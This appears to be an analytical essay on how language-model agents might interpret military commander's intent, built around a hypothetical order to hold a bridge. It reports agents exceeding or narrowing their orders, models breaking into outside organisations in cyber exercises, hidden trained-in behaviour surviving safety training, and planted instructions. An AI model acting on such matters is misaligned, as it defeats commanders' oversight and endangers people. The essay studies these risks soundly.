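For Arden, the parts of the order would be *hold*, *battalion commander*, *agent*, *bridge*, a map reference, *until 0600* and *enable convoy crossing*. A program can reject an order with a missing part or an unknown place. The map reference would resolve the confusion between Arden's two bridges, provided the colonel entered the right one. Such checks need no training data and give the same answer every time, but they cover only the order's form, so "until 0600" passes whether the colonel means a fixed departure time or the earliest moment the guard may leave.

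Hieb and Schade (2007) described why intent is hard to express in a formal language. An order has to be unambiguous enough for automatic processing, yet expressive enough to convey the commander's goals and concept of the operation. Task words such as "hold" are also difficult. A captain knows how to hold a bridge, but a robot that cannot plan needs the task broken down into actions it can execute. A language-model agent can plan those actions itself, so the order can stay short, but the commander then has to find out how the agent interpreted "hold".

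### From free text to goals and constraints

A commander could instead write freely and let a model fill in the form. Tambwekar, Dodeja and colleagues (2023) tried this with the board game Risk in *A Computational Interface to Translate Strategic Intent from Unstructured Language*. In their study, 230 people each placed 14 troops on a map where two opponents had already placed theirs. The players recorded their intent by rating six goals from −100 to 100 and listing up to eight constraints, then described their strategy in prose. For the goal "maximise battles", 100 meant fighting as often as possible and −100 as rarely as possible. A typical constraint was that the player must have troops on the red continent.

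The researchers used the resulting 1,053 examples to train RoBERTa, a small language model, to recover the form from the prose:

1. The model processed the description and the list of troop placements.
2. For each goal, it chose one of five bands on the scale.
3. It filled up to eight slots from a list of 190 possible constraints.

They then compared it with 114 people and with the version of ChatGPT based on GPT-3.5, using 30 new examples:

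| Interpreter | Goals correct, out of 6 | Constraints correct, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 2.76 | 5.53 |
| People | 1.87 | 4.28 |
| ChatGPT | 2.10 | 3.80 |

The trained model did better than the people but still got fewer than half the goals right. Picking bands at random would get 1.2 right. The people had seen only one worked example, so part of the model's lead probably came from practice with the scales. The players had filled in the form before they wrote their prose, and Tambwekar and colleagues acknowledge that this may have led them to reuse its terms. A colonel's order would give a model less help of this kind. The researchers did not have an agent play the game from the extracted goals, so the scores measure agreement with the form, not success in carrying out the intent.

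Dutch researchers took the idea to soldiers. Schadd, Sternheim and colleagues (2025), in *How a machine can understand the command intent*, start from a practical problem in planning. A computer can try out many courses of action in a simulator, but it can't rank them without knowing what the commander wants, and programming that by hand takes time. Their tool works in three steps:

1. It analyses the language and grammar of a freely written intent to find the relevant information.
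2. It shows the commander a visual representation of what it found, as a backbrief.
3. It turns the intent into a measure of effectiveness, a score that a computer can calculate for each course of action.

Schadd and colleagues devised a numerical measure of how well the tool had understood an intent. They also tested the results with platoon commanders of the 11th Airmobile Brigade, who were pleasantly surprised by how much the tool understood and appreciated the feedback. Their reaction is encouraging, but people can like a display and still overlook an error in it. A stricter test would be to plant mistakes in the display and count how many the commanders caught.

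The measure of effectiveness may be the most revealing part of such a tool, because it requires numbers that the commander never gave. Suppose one plan for Arden gets 38 trucks across with two casualties, and another gets 30 across with none. If the score is the number of trucks minus *w* for each casualty, the first plan scores 38 − 2*w* and the second 30, so the first scores higher whenever *w* is below 4. The order doesn't include a value for *w*. The colonel might refuse to set one, but would at least learn that the program was assuming a value.

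A mistake in extraction can also spread. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* proposes that planners test several friendly plans in a simulated war game against the enemy's most likely plan. If the model had left the convoy out of the purpose, all the friendly plans could share the error, and comparing them would not reveal it.

### The bridge order as a form

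An agent could turn "Hold the bridge at Arden until 0600 so that the relief convoy can cross" into this:

| Part | Entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The convoy crosses the bridge | The order |
| Constraint | Keep the bridge standing and the road clear for trucks | Inferred from the purpose |
| Constraint | Stay out of the neighbouring company's area | Unit boundary on the map |
| Stop | At 0600, if the last truck has crossed | The order, plus a guess |
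| Report | At once if the bridge is damaged | Inferred from the purpose |
| Report | If the convoy is not in sight by 0530 | A guess |

The last column saves the colonel time by identifying the guesses, which need the closest look. If the company is needed elsewhere at 0630, the colonel can correct the line about the last truck.

The form's first line also loses part of the order's meaning, because it requires the convoy to cross *the bridge* when the order requires only that it be able to cross. If the bridge falls, a program that checks only this goal will record a failure even while the trucks are driving through the ford. The form doesn't rank its entries either, so the agent can't tell how much danger to accept to keep the road clear. Its two constraints are also far from a complete list. Pigeau and McCann warned that a commander can't spell out every unacceptable way to do a job, so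 a program that treats whatever the form doesn't forbid as permitted would have too much freedom.

### Whether full specification defeats mission command

A colonel who had to write such a form for every order would be close to prescriptive command. Marine Corps Association's *The Decline of the Mission/The Rise of Intent* calls missions, tasks and schemes of manoeuvre "fickle", because one major change in the situation can make them outdated. Intent lasts longer, and the article argues that a statement of intent should not suggest how to accomplish the mission. Most lines in the Arden form can become outdated in the same way as missions and tasks. They are also hard to write, because everything must be made explicit, and Freestone notes that even new programmers struggle more with this than with vocabulary.

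This is a good argument against making the colonel write orders in a formal language, but it is weaker if the agent fills in the form. The colonel gives one sentence, the agent returns six lines, and the colonel corrects two of them. The order stays short, and the form is only a written backbrief.

The agent may still treat an approved form as a second, stricter order. For example, it may stay at a fallen bridge because the colonel agreed to a line about it. The colonel should therefore make clear that the purpose overrides the other entries. Twenty agents with six lines each would also give the colonel 120 lines to check, so the harness should show the guesses first.

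### Correct words and a different action

An agent might fill in every line correctly and then act on a different reading of the intent. People also act differently from what they said they would do. *Words or Deeds?* (2026) cites donation experiments in which some people agreed to give money and then gave less or nothing. It also cites a study in which observers overestimated how often others would keep their promises and could not reliably tell which ones they would break. A colonel could likewise trust a fluent backbrief too much.

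*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a "knowing-doing gap" in models, which can state the turn-taking solution to a coordination game and then fail to follow it. Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, looked for such a gap in 5,760 runs on workplace rules. They gave three models identical role descriptions, memories and rules. They asked each model how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure, had it choose an action in a specific case, and then challenged the choice. All three professed strong commitment to the rules but differed significantly in how often they kept them under pressure, so their assurances were no help in choosing between them. A unit that replaces the model behind its agent should therefore repeat its trials, even if the new model's backbriefs sound the same.

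A commander learns even less by asking an agent what it would do in a hypothetical case. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, had models predict how often they would do things such as abandon a correct answer when a user objected. When the models had only a description of the situation, their predictions had an average correlation of 0.04 with their behaviour, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Showing them the exact test questions raised this to 0.24, but asking about "capable AI agents in general" did just as well, at 0.28. The models also predicted harmful behaviour less often for themselves than for AI agents in general, by about 15 percentage points when they had only the description. The models tested included Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, and the larger models were not clearly better at predicting themselves. A backbrief may be more reliable than these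 predictions, because it describes a particular task the agent is about to start.

Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, tested something closer to a backbrief. Three open models wrote a plan for a task and then carried it out one action at a time, with the plan in front of them. A program checked whether they completed the planned steps in order, allowing extra actions in between. They did so in 12.1% to 67.9% of runs, depending on the model and the type of task. The abstract's range of 22–45% leaves out the highest and lowest results. The models followed long plans least often. On one set of web tasks, DeepSeek-V4 kept to 39.2% of its plans with four or five steps but only 5.9% of those with more than ten.

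The percentages are rough because the program agreed only weakly with two human annotators, and the annotators agreed no better with each other. An agent that drops a step may also be adapting sensibly. Plan quality, as judged by another model, had almost no relation to success on simulated household tasks, which is more worrying for a colonel who approves plans by reading them. The correlation never exceeded 0.18, but most plans scored well, which left little variation to measure.

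Software can hold an agent to the structure of its plan. In the household tasks, this raised DeepSeek-V4's success rate from 48% to as much as 92%. The method that reached 92% carried out several plans and kept the best result, but a convoy can't cross Arden several times to find out which plan works best. Holding the model to one plan it couldn't revise raised its success rate only to 56%, while splitting the task into subgoals under a coordinating program raised it to 84%.

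Agents also drift from plans that others give them. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) examined 21,120 runs of coding agents repairing software, most of which included a plan to follow. When the plan put the repair before the test that reproduces the fault, Devstral-small often wrote the test first, as it did without instructions. Repeating the standard plan every five steps improved success for all four models.

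Liu and colleagues score how closely an agent follows a plan with the geometric mean of three fractions: the share of planned steps it carried out, the share it carried out in the right order, and a fraction that falls with each new kind of action it takes outside the plan. Suppose the agent at Arden plans to clear the barricade, post guards, find the convoy and report. It does the first three in order, never reports, and adds a patrol. Its score is (3/4 × 3/4 × 4/5)^(1/3), or about 0.77. It would get the same score if it had reported but posted no guards, so the colonel needs to see which step is missing as well as the score.

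The harness can turn some lines of the Arden form into checks on actions. It could block any command to fire demolition charges, or alert the colonel when a vehicle crosses the company boundary. These checks work whatever the agent said in its backbrief, but checks like these cannot show whether the agent understands why it is guarding the bridge. To test that, the colonel's staff could run the order in a simulator the evening before, make the convoy 20 minutes late, and see whether the vehicles are still on the bridge at 0610.

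## Literal obedience or inferred intent as the default

In a rehearsal, the agent at Arden might leave the bridge at 0600 with half the convoy still on the far bank. Whether that is a fault depends on what the agent's designers wanted it to do when an order's wording conflicts with the order's apparent purpose. They could make it follow the wording, follow the purpose, or use the purpose only as a reason to do less than the wording allows.

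### The case for tight bounds

Literal execution appeals mainly because a commander can work out beforehand what the agent will do. But an order in ordinary English usually leaves the agent something to infer, such as which bridge it means or what "hold" involves, just as Lucan had to decide at Balaclava which guns Raglan meant. To avoid such inferences, the commander has to set tight bounds, with a map reference, a list of permitted actions and a fixed time. The agent's behaviour is then predictable in any situation, but suitable only in those the commander foresaw.

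Tight bounds also make testing easier. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, requires realistic testing of autonomous weapons against enemies who adapt. Most such weapons also need approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding, and they need new approval if changes to their software, missions or targets take them outside what was approved. An agent that decides guarding a bridge includes clearing the nearby village has in effect given itself a mission that nobody tested. Testers know everything a tightly bounded agent is permitted to do, so they can look for the worst result of each action, even though they can't test it in every situation.

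Literal obedience also makes responsibility clearer. If the colonel orders the agent to fire the demolition charges at 0500 and it does, the decision was his. If the agent fires them because it inferred that he would want them fired, he may have had no fair chance to prevent it. Hepworth and colleagues reply that responsibility never disappears, because people decided to build, approve and deploy the machine. The directive likewise keeps personnel responsible for how they use AI. This establishes who must answer for the result, but not whether that person could have foreseen it. Literal execution doesn't fully solve the problem, since the colonel would also have to answer for a convoy lost because the agent left on time.

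Freestone goes further and advises the Australian Army not to use systems commanded in natural language for tasks that involve high levels of trust or autonomous decisions. Summarising, querying and translating would still be acceptable. Freestone would keep this restriction even if such systems came to understand commands as reliably as people do. That is hard to justify on grounds of language alone, because a colonel who couldn't give the order to an agent would usually give it to a captain, who would misread it just as often. But agents differ from captains in two ways that might justify the restriction. An enemy can plant instructions in the material an agent reads, and one wrong reading can spread across many copies of the same model.

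### One mistake in many copies

Suppose four agents guard four bridges, and the convoy needs only one of them. Each agent has a 10% chance of misreading its order and leaving early. If their mistakes are independent, all four leave in 1 case in 10,000. If they run on the same model and always make the mistake together, all four leave in 1 case in 10. The average number of abandoned bridges is the same either way, but in the second case the extra bridges give the colonel no protection.

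Real agents would fall between these extremes, because each would receive different pictures and reports. But even a partly shared weakness greatly raises the chance that all four leave. If half of each agent's 10% risk comes from a flaw they all have, all four leave about 1 time in 20.

This is a serious argument against relying on a single model but only partly against inference, because four literal agents with the same order would also leave together at 0600. With literal agents, though, the colonel can foresee this and change the deadline.

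Nichols, who wants officers to command agents through intent, accepts that copies of a model can fail together. He points to an experiment in which Anthropic deliberately trained hidden behaviour into models and found that it survived safety training. He also sees an advantage in shared flaws, because engineers who find one can correct it in every copy. An army can't retrain a thousand captains that way. But engineers have to find the flaw before it does harm, and Nichols expects that to require operations whose failure a unit can tolerate. A commander could also put different models at neighbouring bridges, although models that learned from similar text may share some misreadings.

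### The case for inferring intent

Armies adopted mission command because no order can foresee everything, and the argument for inferring intent starts from the same fact. When something unforeseen happens and the commander is out of reach, only the subordinate on the spot can respond. Following the order literally is still a choice, and it can kill people. At Balaclava, Lucan saw no use in the attack but obeyed his orders and sent the cavalry forward, and about 110 men died.

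Military conditions make such moments common. Hepworth and colleagues emphasise that an enemy actively tries to disrupt the links between commanders and machines. A system that needs a continuous link to its operator can fail as soon as the enemy jams that link. Even with a good link, an operator needs time to understand what the machine is reporting, and the delay may remove the speed that made the machine worth using.

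An article in War on the Rocks about myths of autonomy makes a similar point about the Indo-Pacific, where US forces are preparing to fight without reliable communications. It argues that people exercise judgement before deployment, when they authorise the use of force, and that they don't continuously supervise even today's conventional weapons. This supports letting machines act alone, but it doesn't show that they should infer unstated wishes, because a weapon can operate without radio contact within an area and time limit that an officer set beforehand.

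The best reply to this argument is that a need for judgement doesn't prove that the agent has any. The colonel could send a captain instead, or limit the agent to work where a literal mistake does little harm. Models given long planning packets missed most of the conclusions that experts had inferred, and coding agents with vague instructions often changed things they should have left alone. Officers also did poorly in Shattuck's study, but nobody has given officers and agents the same orders and surprises, so the claim that agents should infer intent because officers do rests on an untested comparison.

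### Nichols's agentic units

Nichols argues that armed forces should treat agents as subordinates rather than tools. He takes his standard from a 2012 paper by the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, which says that commanders must understand their subordinates well enough to give them clear intent, and that subordinates must be able to carry it out when out of contact. A commander would therefore learn what an agent can do from its record on individual tasks, give it intent that fits those abilities, and come to trust it by watching how it performs without contact.

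The staffing of Nichols's proposed units shows how much checking he thinks agents that infer intent require. Each unit would have a commander, a deputy and a mission commander. A technical officer would certify the agents, a lawyer would settle their authorities and boundaries before each mission, and five noncommissioned officers would turn the commander's intent into standards. Nichols also expects military orders to set in advance the conditions for aborting or escalating. The agents would therefore infer a good deal about methods but much less about what they were allowed to do.

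He would also have each unit keep its model versions, its mission orders, and records of human interventions and of the tasks agents gave one another. Investigators could then compare what a commander ordered with what the agents did, and count how often the agents exceeded the order. That count would be more useful to other commanders than Nichols's experience with agents on home computers.

One of Nichols's arguments is weak. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command". Nichols reasons that respect requires a choice between following a rule and breaking it, that only subordinates have this choice, and that agents are therefore subordinates. But a system that can't act outside its orders also respects the chain of command in the ordinary sense. The memorandum defines that chain as a succession of individuals,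 which suggests that its members are people, and it treats AI as something for them to steer and control.

Nichols concedes a lot by excluding kinetic force (physical attack), because this keeps agents away from many decisions where a mistake can't be undone. But the cyber operations he would start with are not obviously safe either. Australian doctrine usually calls for prescriptive command in offensive cyber operations, and Anthropic's models broke into outside organisations during cyber exercises.

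### Meaningful human command

Much of the debate over autonomous weapons has concerned "meaningful human control". Hepworth and colleagues define it broadly as a relationship in which an operator directly oversees a system and can intervene. Drawing on earlier reviews, they list four usual requirements. The operator needs training and good information, there must be time and a means to intervene, the system must be reliable and well tested, and someone must be accountable for it throughout its life.

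They propose replacing this with "meaningful human command", in which the commander would delegate authority to the machine much as to a human subordinate. The machine would act on its own within the commander's intent. The commander would still limit its behaviour with a set of controls but would not have to watch every action.

Their case for this is stronger on what armies need than on what machines can do. They reproduce ratings from a 2020 paper by Bunker, who judged which principles of mission command could apply to machines:

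| Principle | Applies to machines? | Hepworth and colleagues' comment |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | No | A commander may have confidence in a machine, but it can't return the trust |
| Shared understanding | Yes and no | Researchers disagree about whether it extends to moral questions |
| Commander's intent | Yes and no | Intent can set bounds, but the battlefield may leave the context unclear |
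| Mission orders | Yes and no | Broad missions contain implied actions |
| Disciplined initiative | Yes and no | Complex settings make it likelier that the machine exceeds its bounds |
| Risk acceptance | Yes | A machine can calculate risk and choose an action |

The ratings are one writer's judgement, made before agents like those of 2026 existed. Some of the doubts may be less serious now, because current models can find many of the implied tasks in an order. However, the rating for risk acceptance looks too generous. An agent can estimate that staying at Arden means a 5% chance of losing a vehicle, but under mission command the commander must decide whether the convoy is worth that risk and answer for accepting it.

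When an order stops making sense, an agent most needs the four principles marked "yes and no". Meaningful human command therefore describes a relationship that would suit a competent agent, but it doesn't show that agents are competent enough for it. It also doesn't specify what the agent should do when an order's wording and intent conflict, beyond the general duty to use disciplined initiative.

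Kate Devitt's earlier version of the idea, which Hepworth and colleagues describe, gives a more definite answer. It borrows from advance care directives, in which patients record the treatment they would want if they became unable to speak for themselves. A commander would similarly decide beforehand which well-bounded actions a machine may take in a range of situations. At Arden, the colonel could authorise the agent to guard the ford if the bridge fell and nobody answered the radio, so the agent would not need to infer permission.

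### Inferring limits but not permissions

A compromise would let an agent infer limits on what it may do but never additional permissions. A literal agent chooses from the actions that the order authorises. An agent that follows inferred intent chooses from the actions it believes the commander would want, even if the order does not authorise them. Under the compromise, an agent chooses only from actions that the order authorises and that it believes the commander would want.

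Suppose the order allows the agent to place its vehicles anywhere on the bridge. The agent infers that the convoy needs a clear road, so it doesn't park across both lanes. It may also think the colonel would like it to clear the village on the far bank, but it stays out because the order doesn't authorise this.

If an agent uses inferred intent only to rule out actions its commander has approved, a wrong inference may make it do less, but can't make it take an action he didn't approve. The same is true if an enemy plants a false clue about his wishes. Testers still have only a short list of actions to check, as they would with a literal agent, and the agent can avoid some of the harm that pure literalism would cause.

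Directive 3000.09 similarly requires autonomous weapons to complete an engagement within a time, an area and other constraints that are consistent with the intentions of the commander and operator. A weapon that can't do this must end the engagement or get more input from the operator before it continues. The commander's intentions can thus require the weapon to stop, but they don't authorize it to attack something else. This makes sense for most attacks, because a commander can usually order another one later but can't undo one that hit the wrong people.

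The compromise wrongly assumes that doing less is always safe. Suppose the colonel has ordered the agent to keep the barricade at Arden closed to everyone except the relief convoy. The enemy begins shelling the far bank, and 200 villagers run to the bridge. The radio is dead, so the agent can't ask for new orders. It believes the colonel would want the villagers to cross, but the order doesn't permit it to let them through, so it keeps the barricade closed during the shelling.

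A literal agent would do the same. An agent that followed inferred intent would open the barricade and probably save lives. It might also be wrong, because the colonel may have closed the bridge after a warning that enemy fighters would try to cross among refugees. The compromise rules out that mistake, but it leaves the villagers under fire even when there was no such warning. Its supporters could answer that the colonel should have written an exception for refugees. That is fair, since refugees are easy to foresee in a war, but the compromise then depends on foresight almost as much as literal execution does.

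It can also be unclear whether an inference adds a limit or a permission. If "until 0600" means the agent may not leave before then, staying until 0620 is within the order. If it means the agent must leave at 0600, staying longer requires a permission that nobody gave. The agent has to interpret the deadline before it can apply the rule.

An agent can also infer a limit its commander didn't intend. In Churchill's view, Troubridge did this when he took a warning about "superior forces" to apply to the *Goeben* and let it escape. Commanders may find this kind of mistake harder to detect than overreach, because an agent that does too little leaves less evidence of what it decided.

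Some limits also come from outside the chain of command. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Pentagon acted against Anthropic early in 2026, after the company refused to drop contract safeguards against using its models for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. NSPM-11 now directs national security agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system their people depend on. If an agent at Arden declined to open fire, the colonel would need to know whether it had inferred a limit from his order or learned one from its developer. The agent should therefore report the reason for every limit it adds.

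### What the US rules require

Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't ban any type of them, as the War on the Rocks article points out. The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes a British policy of "meaningful human control" through involvement that fits the context, and a NATO principle of appropriate judgement and care. These phrases concern how much people should be involved and leave open whether a machine should follow the wording of an order or its purpose.

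The directive would also leave out much of what happens at Arden. It excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms and systems that aren't weapons, so it wouldn't apply to an agent with a camera and a few unarmed vehicles. If the vehicles carried guns, the rule about the commander's intentions would govern their attacks but not the decision to leave the bridge at 0600.

The directive could also miss a misreading that occurs earlier, during planning. An agent might wrongly conclude from a vague order that the colonel wants a village shelled, and add the village to a target list that a human crew then uses. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating target-selecting software as a weapon system in its own right. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, the House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence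 bill would require the Pentagon to extend the directive to mission planning. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change".

NSPM-11, which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, gave the defense secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and called for a review every year after that. Neither the update's publication nor its contents have been confirmed, so the 2023 text is the version to compare with the arguments about defaults. Meanwhile, the department is preparing a force that would need clear rules. Vincent reports that the planned Autonomous Warfare Command now has an approved mission, and that guidance on setting it up was due to go to the joint force on 4 December.

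The memorandum itself doesn't choose between literal execution and inference. It requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and its definitions favour different defaults:

- **Reliability** is performing as required under given conditions, which tight bounds make easier to test.
- **Robustness** is keeping up performance in varied circumstances, including ones outside the intended conditions. An agent that follows only the wording will often lack it.
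- **Steerability** is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives. This is closer to following a purpose than a list of instructions.
- **Controllability** is the ability to monitor a system and correct it. A commander loses this when the radio fails, unless someone has built in limits beforehand.

Nguyen and Horowitz note in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that the memorandum places accountability for AI in the military chain of command and not with outside regulators. But the passage that makes commanders accountable is mainly about civil liberties, privacy and unlawful surveillance, and doesn't address a commander whose agent carried out a reasonable order in an unreasonable way.

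Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth that a rapid update to the Pentagon's autonomous weapons policy could put US and allied troops at risk. He asked what Hegseth would do if the update shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, wants narrower changes to the definitions because people still disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, expects the policy to distinguish between levels of risk and to change more often than before, according to Army Times' *Pentagon policy isn’t keeping pace with autonomous weapons, senators argue*. Different rules for different risks would suit orders like the one at Arden better than a single default for everything an agent does.

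### Reversibility, time and contact

How sure an agent should be before it departs from the wording of an order depends on what each mistake would cost. Let *r* be the chance that the commander would want the departure. Let K be the loss from keeping to the wording when the commander wanted the departure, and D the loss from departing when the commander didn't. Departing has the lower expected loss when

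(1 − r)D < rK

which is the same as r > D ÷ (D + K).

Suppose the convoy is late and the agent can't reach the colonel. If it wrongly leaves at 0600, the trucks must cross an unguarded bridge, for a loss of 100. If it wrongly stays, it reaches its next task 20 minutes late, for a loss of 10. It should stay if there is more than about a 9% chance that the colonel would want it to.

Suppose enemy tanks are approaching and the agent is considering whether to blow up the bridge. If it wrongly leaves the bridge standing, the loss is 100. If it wrongly destroys the bridge, the convoy can't cross at all, and the loss is 1,000. The agent should fire the charges only if it is more than 91% sure that the colonel would want it to. A strictly literal agent would follow the order both here and in the case of the late convoy. If there were an even chance that the colonel wanted the agent to depart from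 the order, following it would be the better choice for the charges but the worse one for the late convoy.

Overconfidence makes the difference between these cases more important. Suppose the agent puts *r* at 95% when it is really 60%, an error within the range that Matsnev found for GPT-5.1's confidence in its actions. The error does no harm with the late convoy, because staying is right at either figure. With the charges, the agent blows up the bridge at an expected loss of 400, compared with 60 for leaving it alone. A flat ban on demolition without explicit permission would therefore do better than the agent's own judgement, while a flat ban on staying past 0600 would do worse.

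The effects of waiting matter as much as the effects of acting. If the bridge has already fallen and the convoy is approaching in the dark, sending a vehicle to warn it may cost almost nothing, while staying at the assigned post could kill the first driver. These defaults follow for an agent whose ability to infer intent is still uncertain:

| Contact with the colonel | Time | Effect of departing from the wording | Default |
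|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Enough for a reply | Any | Keep to the order and ask |
| Good | Too short for a reply | Easy to undo | Serve the purpose and report at once |
| None | Any | Easy to undo | Serve the purpose and keep trying to report |
| None | Enough to wait | Hard to undo | Wait, and keep trying to reach someone |
| Good or none | Too short to wait | Hard to undo | Do only what the colonel authorised beforehand |

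An action is easy to undo only if its effects on other people can also be easily undone. Vehicles sent into the neighbouring company's area can drive back, but a patrol there might open fire on them first. The agent should therefore treat crossing a boundary or using force as hard to undo, even when its own part is brief.

Following the last row can have terrible results. It might for the villagers at the barricade, if the agent judged that letting strangers across was hard to undo. The colonel can reduce that danger by adding a few permissions to the order before contact fails: "If you can't reach me, stay until the last truck is across, guard the ford if the bridge falls, and let civilians cross on foot after a search. Don't fire the charges."
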